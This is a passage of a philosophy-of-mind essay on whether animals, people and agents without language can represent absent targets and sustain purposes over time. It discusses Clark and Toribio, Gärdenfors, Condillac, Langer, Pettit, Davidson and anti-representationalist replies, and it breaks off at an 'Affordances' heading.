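# Whether agents without symbols can represent what is absent and hold purposes over time

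## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Much of what animals, people, robots and computer programs do concerns things that are not in front of them. A cat waits for a mouse that has gone out of sight. A person buys beans for tomorrow's coffee. Philosophers, psychologists who study animals and researchers in artificial intelligence have asked how behaviour can be directed at what is absent, and whether this requires language or some other system of symbols. There is also a related dispute, mostly among philosophers, about whether explaining such behaviour requires referring to something inside the agent that stands for the absent thing.

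An *absent target* is something that an agent's behaviour is directed at but that currently sends the agent no usable signal. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio introduced the idea in 1994 as part of their account of "representation-hungry" problems. Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* gives the example of someone shopping for tomorrow's coffee. The shopper can see the shelves and the bag of beans but gets no signal from tomorrow's cup. Absent targets include past and future things, hidden things, and things that may never exist.

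### A tool for tomorrow

Suppose a creature will visit a termite mound tomorrow, in a place where no sticks grow. It can fish for termites only with a stick, so it has to bring one from where it is today. Great apes do something similar. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), bonobos and orangutans chose a suitable tool, carried it away and kept it to use an hour later, and in a further experiment 14 hours later. But very different mental processes could lead a creature to bring a stick to the mound.

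An agent might act only on what it senses at the moment. *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter on agent design, calls such an agent "purely reactive"; *purely responsive agent* means the same thing. The chapter's example is a thermostat, which turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off otherwise. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its next action, and a purely responsive agent's policy is a function $P \to A$ from present percepts to actions. Such an agent can still arrive at a mound with a stick if its policy is "pick up any stick in view, and keep hold of any stick in hand", because the stick in its hand provides a fresh signal at every step. But it cannot carry sticks only on the days before it reaches a mound if those days look the same to it as any others, because the same percept always produces the same action (or the same odds of each action, if the policy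 involves chance).

The creature could also have an internal state that switched on when it passed the mound yesterday and is still on today. The formal description then needs a set $I$ of internal states, a rule $I \times P \to I$ for updating them, and a policy $I \to A$ for choosing actions. The creature takes a stick when the state is on and leaves the sticks alone when it is off. It can therefore act differently on days that look alike, provided the past held some hint of what was coming. *Intelligent Agents* adds that an agent with internal states can do exactly what an agent consulting its whole history of percepts can do, which in general is more than a purely responsive agent can. Still, the internal state need not be about tomorrow. It may just be an effect of seeing the mound yesterday that makes the creature more likely to carry a stick.

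The trace might instead represent tomorrow's task. We would then expect the creature to cope with changes, making another stick if the first one breaks and dropping the stick if it discovers that rain has washed the mound away. A single switch would do any of this only by luck, but a large bank of switches, each wired to the right response, might do all of it. An observer who sees only the behaviour can therefore find it hard to tell a creature that represents its task from one that has many such switches.

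Finally, the creature might tell itself in words what the stick is for. It can say the words whenever it likes, even when it is no longer hungry, and pass them to a companion who has never seen the mound. It is unclear whether the words add anything to a representation the creature already had, or whether it needed them to have that representation at all.

### Three senses of "non-symbolic"

An agent might count as "non-symbolic" because it has no memory, no inner representations, or no conventional signs such as words. The example already separates some of these. The creature with a switch has memory but arguably no representation, and the creature that represents its task seems not to need words. A sorting machine that reads the address on each parcel and keeps nothing from one parcel to the next responds to conventional signs without memory.

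Representation without memory is the least familiar combination, and it is easiest to see in a *neural network*. This is a program made of many simple units, each of which adds up weighted numbers from other units and passes on a result. Training sets the weights. A *hidden layer* is a group of units between those that receive the input and those that give the output. Suppose a network handles one camera image at a time and keeps nothing from one image to the next. A pattern of numbers in a hidden layer might still stand in for a car that the image shows only by its shadow. Whether such a pattern really is a representation is a separate question from what the network keeps between images.

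Many disputes run these three things together. In Gärdenfors (1995), in *Speaking About the Inner Environment*, there is a passage by the ethologist Sverre Sjölander on what dogs can communicate. A dog can make it known that it is angry, but has no means of conveying that it was angry yesterday. That is a fact about the dog's signs. Someone who concludes that the dog has no yesterday has moved to a claim about its memory or its representations, and needs another premise to get there. (Gärdenfors does not make this move. He thinks that detached representations, defined below, came before symbols.)

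The same confusion can arise about people. Facchin distinguishes three kinds of representation. Cognitive representations are the states below awareness that cognitive scientists posit to explain behaviour, mental representations include beliefs and imaginings, and public representations include utterances, paintings and stop signs. Philosophers who call themselves anti-representationalists reject cognitive representations, but Facchin, who is one, knows of none who has denied public ones. So their view does not imply that timetables are useless, and the fact that a person plans a journey with one is not enough to refute it.

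### What makes an inner state a representation

The definition that Clark and Toribio relied on comes from the philosopher John Haugeland. As Facchin restates it, a system is representational just in case:

1. it coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present;
2. it does so by having something else "stand in" for that thing;
3. the stand-in belongs to a general representational scheme.

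For the creature with the stick, the mound is the thing not reliably present, and some state of its brain would stand in for it. To be part of a scheme rather than a lone switch, this state would need related states for other mounds, other foods and other days.

Facchin objects that the definition is circular because it mentions a *representational* scheme, which uses the notion it is supposed to explain. This seems right about the wording. One could try to describe the scheme without that word, as a family of inner states that varies regularly with a family of things in the world, so that one state goes with a mound to the north and a similar state with a mound to the south. But the definition would then depend mostly on "standing in". Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, finds near consensus that representations stand in for something else, but no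 agreement on what standing in consists of.

The phrase "not reliably present" also causes trouble, because many philosophers read it as a requirement of decoupling, roughly that a state must be separable from the thing it represents. The essay *Representation and "reliable presence"* argues that such accounts are ambiguous in several ways and recommends teleological accounts instead, which are based on what a state is for. Ward is more sympathetic to decoupling but also finds it ambiguous, and lists six versions from the literature. Two of them matter for the creature with the stick. In one, an inner state can occur without the stimulus it stands for, which bears on whether the creature can have the mound in mind when the mound is absent. In the other, an inner state can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours, which bears on whether the creature has a purpose.

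A workable, non-circular definition of *representation* is an inner state that stands in for something and guides behaviour towards it, even when that thing is absent. The definition leaves "stands in" unexplained, so there will be borderline cases.

### Cued and detached representations

In *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (1995), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors distinguishes representations by what triggers them. A *cued representation* stands for something present in the current situation, while a *detached representation* stands for something that is neither present nor triggered by a recent situation.

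Reflexes rank below both of these. Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, give the example of phototaxis, movement steered by light, where a signal leads to behaviour without any representation in between. They think representation begins when the animal adds information to its sensory input. A chicken that sees a certain silhouette in the sky and takes it for a hawk has added something, and could be wrong. Its hawk representation is cued, because the silhouette prompted it.

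Cued representations can include representations of things an animal no longer perceives. A cat sitting outside a mouse-hole anticipates where the mouse will appear, even though it can no longer see or hear the mouse. Brinck and Gärdenfors classify this as an advanced form of cued representation because the mouse's presence in that same situation prompted it. Gärdenfors treats delayed responses in the same way. In a typical delayed-response test, an animal watches food go under one of two cups, has to wait, and then chooses. The food is out of sight when the animal chooses, but the representation is cued because something recent triggered it. An animal can therefore have memory, and even represent hidden things, without having any detached representations.

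Gärdenfors's standard example of the detached kind is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips the leaves and comes back to fish with it. The chimpanzee thinks of a twig when none is there to prompt the thought. Brinck and Gärdenfors also count a rat's inner map of a maze, because the rat can represent where the food is from somewhere else in the maze. They note that the rat's map depends on an existing place that the rat has visited, whereas the chimpanzee represents a tool that does not exist yet and that it might fail to make.

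Osvath and Gärdenfors (2005), in *Oldowan Culture and the Evolution of Anticipatory Cognition*, acknowledge that they cannot draw a sharp line between cued and detached representations. It is unclear how recent a trigger must be to count as "recent", and the tool for tomorrow falls near the boundary. If the creature saw the mound yesterday evening and picks up a stick this morning, its representation of the mound could be called cued, with yesterday's sighting as the trigger. It could also be called detached if the creature can call up the mound independently of where it saw it, which is how Osvath and Gärdenfors describe a detached memory. The second test seems better because the first depends on an arbitrary number of hours, but it is much harder to apply to an animal that cannot report what it is thinking of.

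Osvath and Gärdenfors also distinguish two kinds of planning by what is detached. The termite-fishing chimpanzee has a detached representation of a stick, but its representation of the need is cued because it is hungry now. They call this immediate planning. Anticipatory planning requires a detached representation of a future need, as when a person who has just eaten saves food because they expect to be hungry tomorrow. A creature that carries a stick overnight might be doing either, depending on whether it already wants termites.

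### Natural and conventional signs

A *natural sign* is an event that indicates another because the two regularly occur together, as smoke and fire do. People cannot change what it indicates by agreement. A *conventional sign*, or *symbol*, such as a word or a numeral, gets its meaning from shared use and can be produced at will, so a person can say "fire" when there is no fire.

Gärdenfors instead distinguishes signals from symbols by what they refer to. A signal refers to a cued representation and a symbol to a detached one, and convention plays no part. The two approaches agree that the honeybee's dance is not a symbol, though for different reasons. Gärdenfors classes the dance as a signal, even though it indicates the direction and distance of nectar that is out of sight, because bees dance only in a cued way. As the psychologist Ernst von Glasersfeld observed, nobody has seen them communicate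 about a place without coming from it or going to it. On the definition by shared use and free production, the dance is not a symbol because a bee cannot produce it freely, for example to refer to last week's clover.

If an animal learned a conventional sign, such as a plastic token for "banana", but used it only with a banana in view, the token would be a symbol by the first definition and a signal by Gärdenfors's. This difference matters for experiments in which trained animals use tokens or numerals, because success with a sign does not by itself show that the animal can use it to think about something absent.

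### Purposes and mere end states

Many processes reliably lead to a later state without aiming at it. The heartbeat distributes oxygen around the body, but Ward, borrowing the example from the philosopher Carolyn Price, points out that it would be odd to describe it as a command to do so. Ward calls a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour a *trigger*. The heartbeat is one, and so is the firing of a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract. Saying that a trigger represents its result adds nothing, because the causal account already explains everything.

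A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time of day and how much cash they have. Their intention is a single state that can lead to the same outcome through whichever behaviour is available. Ward proposes that a state which shapes action is a representation if and only if it can make a specific causal contribution to an outcome through different behaviours. The word "specific" excludes, for instance, the brain states that keep a person upright while they throw a ball, because throwing needs these states but they are not directed at throwing in particular. The word "can" means that the person may go to the shop every time, so long as the same intention would have sent them to the neighbour if the shop had been shut.

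This gives a way to distinguish between two creatures that both reach the mound with a stick. If a creature has the stick only because of a fixed habit of carrying sticks, then arriving with one was a result of the habit and not a purpose. If the same inner state would have led it to fetch another stick after losing the first, or to strip a branch when there were no loose sticks, it was guided by a purpose. Osvath and Gärdenfors treat food-storing squirrels as a case of habit. On their account, the squirrel has no representation of winter, and its gathering is an innate pattern that does not adjust to circumstances. The claim that the pattern does not adjust is empirical, and an experiment could overturn it.

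Having a purpose also requires less than having a plan. Osvath and Gärdenfors count an organism as planning only if it represents a goal and a starting situation and can represent a partly ordered set of actions leading from one to the other. The person who wants the last ingredient can want it without having worked out any steps. A purpose can also be brief, since an intention to grasp a cup can pass Ward's test and be over in a second. A *purpose extended over time* is a goal that continues to guide action after the situation in which the agent formed it has passed. The creature with the stick needs a purpose that lasts through a night's sleep, unless seeing the stick beside it in the morning is enough to start it walking again.

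## Arguments that conventional signs free thought from the present

If the creature in the termite example sets off in the morning only because it wakes up next to its stick, then its thought of the mound depends on the stick. Some philosophers have argued that creatures without language can think of absent things only when something present prompts them. On their view, words allow people to do so without such a prompt.

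### Condillac and Langer

The French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac gave an early version of this argument in his *Essay on the Origin of Human Knowledge* (1746). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac*, he distinguished three kinds of sign. An accidental sign is something that makes a creature imagine another thing because it has often met the two together. For example, someone who has often heard a cock crow at dawn will imagine dawn when they hear a cock. Natural signs are the cries and gestures that people and animals produce by instinct. Smoke, now the textbook example of a natural sign, would be an accidental sign of fire in his scheme. Instituted signs are those a creature produces to make itself or others think of something, as when a person imitates a cock to mean "dawn".

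Condillac thought that only instituted signs give people control over imagination and attention, because people can produce these signs whenever they like. An accidental sign, such as a cock's crow, prompts an idea only when it happens to occur. Aarsleff (2012), in his *Introduction* to Condillac's *Essay*, describes this control as mastery over ideas, which lets people connect them at will. Animals have at best instinctive cries, so Condillac concluded that they recall an absent object only when they meet a present one that they associate with it. He also said that animals have no memory, but in the *Essay* "memory" means only recalling the signs or circumstances that went with an object. He called picturing the object itself "imagination".

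The American philosopher Susanne Langer drew a similar distinction between signs and symbols in *Philosophy in a New Key* (1942). She used "sign" narrowly, for anything that indicates that something exists, has happened or is about to happen. A symbol only makes someone think of the thing. In an extract on The Victorian Web, she gives the example of mentioning a Mr. Smith. The listener may start gossiping about him, which they would never do if he were in the room. If the speaker then raises their eyebrows and looks at the door, the listener stops, because this is a sign that Smith is coming. In *The Lord of Creation* (1944), Langer concluded that symbols free thought from immediate stimuli, and that this is the essential difference between human and animal minds. In *Thinking and Experience* (1953), the British philosopher H. H. Price also treated understanding a sign as tied to the sign's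 presence.

These arguments are consistent with wordless animals being directed at absent things. Condillac allowed that animals can imagine an absent object when a present one prompts them. Langer noted that signs can refer to things distant in space and time, so an animal that takes shelter when clouds gather is responding to a storm that has not arrived. But she and Condillac thought animals have no way to think about the storm when the sky is clear.

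### The argument in premises

Leaving aside the differences between these authors, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A creature without conventional signs thinks of an absent thing only when something present prompts it to.
2. A creature with conventional signs can produce them whenever it likes.
3. Producing a sign makes the creature think of what the sign stands for.
4. So a creature with conventional signs can think of absent things whenever it likes, and a creature without them cannot.

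Premises 2 and 3 are about creatures that have signs, so the claim about creatures that lack them depends entirely on premise 1. Condillac and Langer gave weak evidence for premise 1.

Condillac cited two boys as evidence. One had grown up among bears in the woods between Lithuania and Poland. He could not speak when he was found, and after he learned to speak he could not recall his earlier life. But he might still have thought about yesterday's berries while he lived in the woods. Most adults cannot recall being one year old either. The other boy had been deaf until he suddenly gained his hearing. After learning to speak, he reported that he had previously had no notion of death or God. His report does little to show whether he could think of absent food or an absent parent. The examiners had asked him only about religion, and Condillac himself regretted that they had not asked about more.

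Langer's evidence was that animals are realists, in that sheep do not seem to fear phantom sheep and birds do not worship a divine thunderbird. Even if this is right, it suggests only that animals do not dwell on things they have no reason to believe in. A jay could be a realist in this sense and still think, without any reminder, of where it hid food.

Condillac later thought he had drawn too sharp a line, and his *Treatise on Sensations* (1754) and *Treatise on Animals* (1755) allow that animals reflect without language. The first contains something like a counterexample to premise 1. Condillac imagines a statue that has smell as its only sense, no language and no ability to move. When a smell is unpleasant, the statue can only try to distract itself by remembering or imagining another. So a being without signs turns to an absent smell because it wants to. One could reply that the unpleasant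 smell prompts it, but if any discomfort counts as a prompt, then people with language rarely think unprompted, and the contrast with animals mostly disappears.

The second premise, that sign users can produce signs whenever they like, raises a problem. Suppose someone sitting in a bare room says "mound". If something in the room reminded them of the mound, this thought had a prompt too. If they were already thinking of the mound, the thought came before the word. And if the word came out at random, they did not control it. A defender of the argument has to explain how a person can use words to reach a thought they are not already having.

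The third premise, that producing a sign makes its user think of what it stands for, is true only of users who can already think of that thing. Salay (2019), in *Learning How to Represent*, gives the example of someone shouting that the oil is smoking. The people in the room respond to the state of the oil, while her cat pricks up its ears and responds to the noise. The cat could hear the words many times without thinking of oil. So if words help, they seem to help users call up a representation they already have or can put together. It is less clear that words could supply one from nothing.

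Langer also used "symbol" more broadly than the argument needs, counting memory images as well as words and pictures. A creature that can picture the mound already has a symbol in her sense. So one can agree with her that symbols free thought from the present without thinking that conventional signs are necessary. She also said that nothing properly called thought is possible without language, but that is a separate claim, and it fits awkwardly with her view that dreaming is a basic kind of symbol use.

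### Asking oneself questions

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a better account of control in *When Minds Converse* (2024). The book imagines "humanoids", who are like humans in every way that does not depend on language, and who then acquire a simple language. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Pettit argues that such a language would only combine abilities that other animals have separately. Vervet monkeys give different calls for different predators, and monkeys that hear a call take the right kind of cover, but the callers do not seem to intend to inform anyone. Chimpanzees do communicate intentionally. In some experiments, a chimpanzee that needs a long stick reaches towards one that is out of range in the next cage, and its neighbour usually sees what it wants and hands the stick over. The humanoids would use signs like the vervets' calls to communicate intentionally,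 as chimpanzees do.

The humanoids would then start to exchange information and ask each other questions. Suppose someone asks a humanoid on higher ground what the animal in the distance is. The humanoid looks up and answers "lion". It may not have noticed the animal before, so in answering it has also informed itself. Pettit thinks the humanoids would soon discover this benefit and learn to think deliberately by asking and answering their own questions.

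Pettit's example involves an animal in plain view, but self-questioning would also explain how words can lead people to think of absent things they did not already have in mind. Someone who asks themselves every evening "What will I need tomorrow?" does not need to be reminded of the mound or already be thinking of it. Trying to answer this general question brings to mind the mound and then the stick. Something has to prompt the question, but the prompt can be a habit that has nothing to do with termites.

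Language might also allow people to examine their thoughts. In a lecture, *Minds that speak control their thought by reasoning*, Pettit contrasts reasoning with what he calls robotic rationality. A robotic agent that believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, comes to believe *q* but has no belief about how these are connected. A reasoner attends to the situation described by the premises and asks whether *q* follows. Pettit thinks sentences make this possible, because a speaker can describe a situation in a sentence and ask whether things are really so. His example is the riddle "Brothers and sisters I have none; but that man's father is my father's son". Most people have to go back over the words before they see that the man is the speaker's son.

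Robotic agents still have beliefs and act to achieve their purposes. Such an agent could therefore take a stick along for tomorrow's task, but it could not consider whether that task is a good reason for taking one.

O'Madagain (2026), in his review *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, explains that Pettit takes conversation to put speakers under pressure to develop new abilities. If one hunter says that the deer are in the valley and another says that they are on the mountain, they cannot hunt together until they settle it, so each has a reason to start keeping track of evidence. In natural selection, a change of environment explains why a new trait spreads but does not produce the trait, and conversation plays the same part here. Because Pettit does not usually claim that words carry the new thoughts, his view mostly avoids an objection that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1975.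 Fodor argued that nobody can learn what a word refers to unless they can already represent that thing, so learning words cannot be what makes representation possible.

O'Madagain and his colleagues tested part of this account in 2022. They gave three- and five-year-olds two successive pieces of evidence about where a marble was, which sometimes conflicted. The three-year-olds went with the most recent evidence and did not check again. But when a child had seen one piece of evidence and then watched a partner choose a different location, the child was significantly more likely to look for more evidence. This fits Pettit's account well. Great apes, by contrast, checked again more often than the three-year-olds when their own evidence conflicted, and largely ignored a partner who chose differently.

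Human children may come to check their beliefs through disagreement with others, but apes come to do so without conversation. As O'Madagain points out, an animal hunting for prey has its own reasons to check again when its information conflicts. These experiments tested whether apes check for evidence, and the evidence was recent, so the results do not show that apes can bring absent things to mind without a prompt. They do show animals managing their own thinking about something hidden, which Condillac believed only signs made possible.

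### Whether only speakers have beliefs

The American philosopher Donald Davidson made a much stronger claim than Condillac's. He held that only creatures with language have propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case. If he was right, a wordless creature has no beliefs about tomorrow's mound, and none about the mound in front of it either. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), reconstructs his main argument as follows:

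1. Anything that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has a concept of belief.
3. Anything that has a concept of belief has language.
4. So anything that has propositional attitudes has language.

The argument is valid, but Roskies argues that no single meaning of "concept of belief" makes the second and third premises both true.

Suppose it means the mature concept of belief, which psychologists test by asking whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. On the standard view, children pass at about four. But two-year-olds say things like "I want the green monkey!", and it is hard to deny that they do. So having beliefs and desires does not require the mature concept. Some researchers think infants understand false belief before they can talk. If so, the mature concept does not require language.

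Davidson seems to have meant something weaker, the understanding that things may not be as one takes them to be. He suggested that surprise is the mark of having this concept. In an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants saw a toy go behind a screen and then a second toy join it. When the screen came down to reveal only one toy, they looked longer than when it revealed two. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. Roskies concludes that surprise does not require language.

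"Concept of belief" also has intermediate meanings. If having the concept means only crediting others with mental states, some animals have it. Low-ranking chimpanzees, for example, take food near a dominant male only when he cannot see it. If it means crediting others with beliefs in particular, Roskies accepts that the evidence from animals is thin. But Davidson gave no argument that a creature needs this ability to have beliefs of its own. Roskies thinks his argument seems convincing because it is easy to read "concept of belief" weakly in the second premise and strongly in the third.

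A defender of Davidson could say that looking longer is not surprise in his sense. An infant's visual system might register a mismatch without the infant realising that it had been wrong. This seems a fair objection to Roskies's use of the looking experiments. But it makes the second premise harder to believe, because it is unclear why believing that there are two toys should require thoughts about one's own mistakes. Whatever we call the infants' state, they were keeping track of hidden toys more than a year before they could talk.

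### The day after tomorrow

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein says that a dog can believe its master is at the door, and then asks whether it can also believe its master will come the day after tomorrow. If it cannot, the reason might be that it cannot think of its master at all while he is away, that it thinks of him only when it sees his coat, or that it expects him but cannot distinguish the day after tomorrow from tomorrow or next week.

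The case for language seems strongest for the ability to expect something on a particular future day. A dog whose master comes every second day might learn to wait at the door on the right days, but a bodily rhythm could explain that. Someone who hears on Monday that a visitor will come on Wednesday, or on a Thursday three weeks away, can act on it without having learned a pattern. Condillac gave a reason why signs might be necessary here. He thought that people need names for ideas too complicated to imagine all at once, including the idea of any number larger than six. The exact limit is doubtful, but it is plausible that a creature without numerals could tell one night from two and could not tell twelve from thirteen.

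Davidson used a similar example, borrowed from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, to argue that animals have no thoughts at all. A dog chases a cat up a maple. Nothing the dog does settles whether it thinks that the cat went up the *tree* or up the *maple*, so Davidson concluded that it has no thought with definite content and therefore no propositional attitude. Roskies replies that even if propositional attitudes and sentences both have definite content, such attitudes require language only if nothing else can have definite content. She also doubts that all human beliefs are so definite.

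A vague thought can be enough to act on. The creature with the stick needs only something like "termites there, after sleeping". It does not need to distinguish a mound from a nest, or Tuesday from Wednesday. So even if thinking about precise dates requires conventional signs, holding a purpose overnight may not.

### Whether representation comes before symbols

In *Cooperation and the Evolution of Symbolic Communication* (2002), Peter Gärdenfors reverses the language-first explanation. He defines a symbol as a sign that refers to a detached representation, and concludes that speakers must have such representations before they can have symbols. Two prisoners in a dark cell can talk about a sunny Pacific island because each already has a representation of such a place or can form one. Gärdenfors calls an animal's detached representations and their relations its "inner world". He borrows the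 psychologist Kenneth Craik's idea of a small-scale model in the head, on which an animal can try out actions before performing them. He thinks that many species have an inner world, and that planning requires one but doesn't require language, which evolved late.

This argument depends partly on the definition, which guarantees that every symbol has a detached representation to refer to. But the definition allows that a conventional sign might help create that representation. For example, parents ask young children what they did yesterday, and perhaps some children learn to join in this routine before they can think about yesterday, and learn to think about it by joining in. Any wordless animal with detached representations counts against the language-first view, and Gärdenfors relies on his usual examples, the rat in the maze and the termite-fishing chimpanzee.

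In 2002 Gärdenfors also believed that only humans plan for future needs, and he conjectured that fully detached language depends on this ability. Later experiments on apes and birds have cast doubt on the first claim, but his view of what language adds does not depend on it. Villagers who want to dig a well, for example, have to coordinate around something that does not exist yet. Each might be able to imagine the well alone, but it is hard to see how they could agree on one without symbols.

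If detached representations do not come from words, they may come from the control of movement, as Pezzulo and Castelfranchi (2007) propose in *The symbol detachment problem*. (By "symbol" they mean an inner representation, not a conventional sign.) An animal reaching for fruit can steer its arm better if it predicts where its hand will be before its senses report back. This prediction concerns something that has not happened. If the animal can later make such predictions without moving, it can compare the results of actions it has not taken. Pezzulo and Castelfranchi describe a similar progression in the psychologist Jean Piaget's work on children. At first a child can keep an object in mind only by continuously tracking it. Later the child can represent a particular ball without tracking it, and then think about a ball it has never seen.

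The middle step of this account is weak. A prediction about where one's hand will be in half a second is a response to the movement now under way, so it is a cued representation. Pezzulo and Castelfranchi suggest that the same machinery was later put to new uses, but this is a hypothesis about how detachment arose, not yet evidence that it happened that way. Still, they make premise 1 of the language-first argument less plausible by describing a possible way to free thought from the present without words.

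The philosopher Nancy Salay thinks both sides put too much inside the head. In *Learning How to Represent*, she argues that creatures can come to use representations without first having inner ones. For her, representation involves a sign, a thing it stands for, and someone who takes the sign to stand for that thing. Nerve cells respond to electrical and chemical signals from other cells, and nobody in the brain reads those signals. The brain may contain structures that mirror the world, as a railway track mirrors a route and guides the train along it. But no one takes the track to stand for the route, and Salay argues that adding more mirroring to the brain will never supply someone who takes its structures to stand for the world.

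Salay therefore looks for the origin of representation in how animals use things around them. In her example, an animal on a ridge sees a fire moving towards its family in the valley. It has learned to respond to smoke as it does to fire, and each now makes it expect the other. Alarmed, it is drawn to the smoke from the smouldering remains of another fire nearby, picks up a smoking branch and waves it. Salay supposes that the animal has no thoughts about what it is doing, but it is using smoke to get the response that fire would get, so the smoke stands in for the fire. She suggests that gestures and then words gradually took over this role because they are easier to produce and combine.

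The animal on the ridge can see the fire, however, so the example does not show it dealing with something absent. Nor does the example of Kanzi, a bonobo who communicates with printed symbols. Salay says that he refers to the past when he points to a bite on his arm and signs "Matata bite", naming another bonobo, but the bite is still there to prompt him. She admits that waving smoke is still very different from using language, and talking about last year's fire is a use of language. Her animals may also have inner representations. If seeing smoke makes an animal expect fire and prepare to flee, its expectation looks like a cued representation. Salay would deny this because nobody takes the expectation for the fire. To that extent, her disagreement with Gärdenfors is about the word "representation".

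In *Representation*, Salay discusses animals that seem to act for the future, such as scrub jays, which hide food and appear to remember what they hid, where, and how long ago. She argues that re-experiencing a past event, or experiencing a possible future one, is still just experiencing something. On her account, the jay is drawn to dig in one place rather than another and doesn't need to represent anything. She would reserve the term "representation-hungry" for problems whose solutions require the explicit use of representations. Under that definition, it is not very surprising if such problems require language, and her view no longer conflicts with the claim that wordless animals can act for tomorrow. But the jay cannot sense tomorrow's conditions today, so something in the bird has to make up for that, and an experience of an event that has not happened sounds a lot like a representation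 of it.

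## Whether dealing with absent things requires inner representations

When an animal acts on something it cannot sense, it seems that something inside the animal must make up for the missing signal. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, used this idea to challenge researchers who hoped to explain the mind without inner representations. Anti-representationalists have replied in several ways and disagree about where the challenge goes wrong.

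### The challenge

By the early 1990s, some researchers had built agents that worked without anything that looked like a representation. Rodney Brooks's mobile robots responded directly to sensor input, and Randall Beer used small networks to control a six-legged walking robot. Some philosophers concluded that cognition in general could do without representations. As Facchin reconstructs the argument, Clark and Toribio accepted the results but not the conclusion. In each case, the agent had a signal it could use. A robot that avoids a wall by sensing it provides little evidence about how anyone plans around a wall that does not exist yet.

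Clark and Toribio called the remaining problems "representation-hungry" and divided them into two types. In one type the target is absent, like tomorrow's coffee. The number 3 also counts as absent when someone solves $x^2 = 9$, because numbers send no signals. In the other type the target is *abstract*, meaning that it sends signals too varied or noisy for the agent to rely on directly. The example is the Pope's belongings. A ring, a robe and a staff look nothing alike, and nothing in their appearance marks them as his. They thought that a system that responds to the belongings as a group has to bring these different inputs under one inner state, which then guides what it does next.

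Clark and Toribio's macaque example involves both absent and abstract things. When macaques fight, support from a high-ranking female often decides the outcome, and she tends to support monkeys who groom her. Macaques therefore benefit from avoiding fights with monkeys they have seen grooming her, and they often do so long after the grooming has ended. The grooming is over and the fight has not begun, so both are absent. Rank is presumably abstract because it shows in many different ways. Clark and Toribio concluded that a good explanation of this behavior will, on the face of it, have to mention representations of the hierarchy and stored knowledge of past grooming.

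They wrote "on the face of it" because they accepted that someone might one day explain such behaviour without representations. They claimed that nobody had done so yet, and that it was too early to dismiss representations altogether. Robert Wilson and Lucia Foglia went further in 2011, writing that a theory of intelligent behaviour with no representations at all faces "insuperable difficulties".

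The macaque example is better evidence of memory than of representation. A macaque that avoids a monkey it saw grooming the female last week, but not another that looks just as dangerous, must have kept some trace of what it saw. But like the switch in the termite example, this trace need not represent anything. It might just be a lasting wariness of that one monkey. We could test this by watching what the macaque does after the female loses her position. Simple wariness would take time to fade, whereas a macaque that represented why the groomer was dangerous could stop avoiding it at once.

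### Imagining as a form of seeing

Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, ask whether the absence of a target is in itself a reason to posit representations, leaving open whether there are other reasons. They describe a woman who always has to walk around a sideboard in her hallway. One day the sideboard is gone, but the lights are off and she walks the same curve as before. If her walking involved a representation of the sideboard when it was there, it presumably still does. If it didn't, it would be odd for the sideboard's removal to create one.

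This is convincing up to a point, but the woman is not successfully dealing with an absent thing, because she is walking around nothing. Degenaar and Myin accept that someone might find the case contrived, so they turn to visual imagery, where the target is normally absent.

They suggest that picturing something means partly going through the process of seeing it. On some theories, seeing is itself an activity. A person sees a red patch by moving their eyes and head, and each movement changes the stimulation in a way that is typical of red patches. Imagining the patch would then be a partial, mostly hidden run of the same routine. Some evidence supports this. Many of the brain areas involved in seeing are also involved in imagery, and people who picture an object tend to make the eye movements they would make when looking at it. Making random eye movements disrupts the image.

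If this is right, imagery involves representations only if seeing does. Someone who already thinks people see without representations has no new reason to posit them for imagery.

The weak point is that a person looking at a red patch gets help from the patch, because each eye movement produces a new sensation that can guide the next movement. When the patch is gone, these sensations stop, yet the person still has to run the routine for a red patch rather than a green one. So something in the person has to do what the patch did. Degenaar and Myin could answer that whatever keeps the routine going need not represent anything, just as the habit of walking in a curve need not. But the habit runs whether or not the woman wants it to, whereas people can picture a red patch when they choose. Degenaar and Myin mention this kind of control and say that anyone who thinks it requires representations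 needs a separate argument. That's fair, but it leaves the control unexplained, and this is the part of imagination that most interested Condillac.

They make a similar reply about abstract targets. You can move a small piece of iron by pushing it, blowing on it or holding a magnet near it, but its movement doesn't represent these causes. So even if many different inputs lead to one inner state, that doesn't show that the state represents what they have in common. This seems right. To show that it does, Clark and Toribio would have to appeal to the state's effects, such as guiding behaviour that suits only the Pope's belongings.

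Degenaar and Myin also briefly suggest that people might learn the kind of thinking only language users can do by being around public symbols. They might then exercise this skill with no symbols in front of them and no representations in their heads. This suggestion is hard to assess without an account of what the skill consists of.

The philosopher Farid Zahnoun similarly charges that the challenge confuses what is to be explained with what explains it. When someone remembers their old school, their remembering is about the school, but it doesn't follow that an explanation of how they remember must mention some smaller item in their brain that is also about the school. Zahnoun suspects that the argument appeals to people mainly because they accept an unscientific principle that like causes like.

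Degenaar and Myin argue against settling this question by definition. We could call a capacity representational because it concerns absent things, and then call every inner state that contributes to it representational for the same reason. But then no discovery about the brain could count for or against the claim that the capacity involves inner representations. The inner states also couldn't help explain why the capacity is representational, since we would be calling them representational only because they contribute to it.

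Although Facchin is also an anti-representationalist, he thinks these critics have misread Clark and Toribio's empirical challenge as a proof from definitions. He seems to be right. In the macaque example, we still have to explain how an animal can act on an event that is over, even if we avoid describing its behaviour in representational terms.

### Affordances

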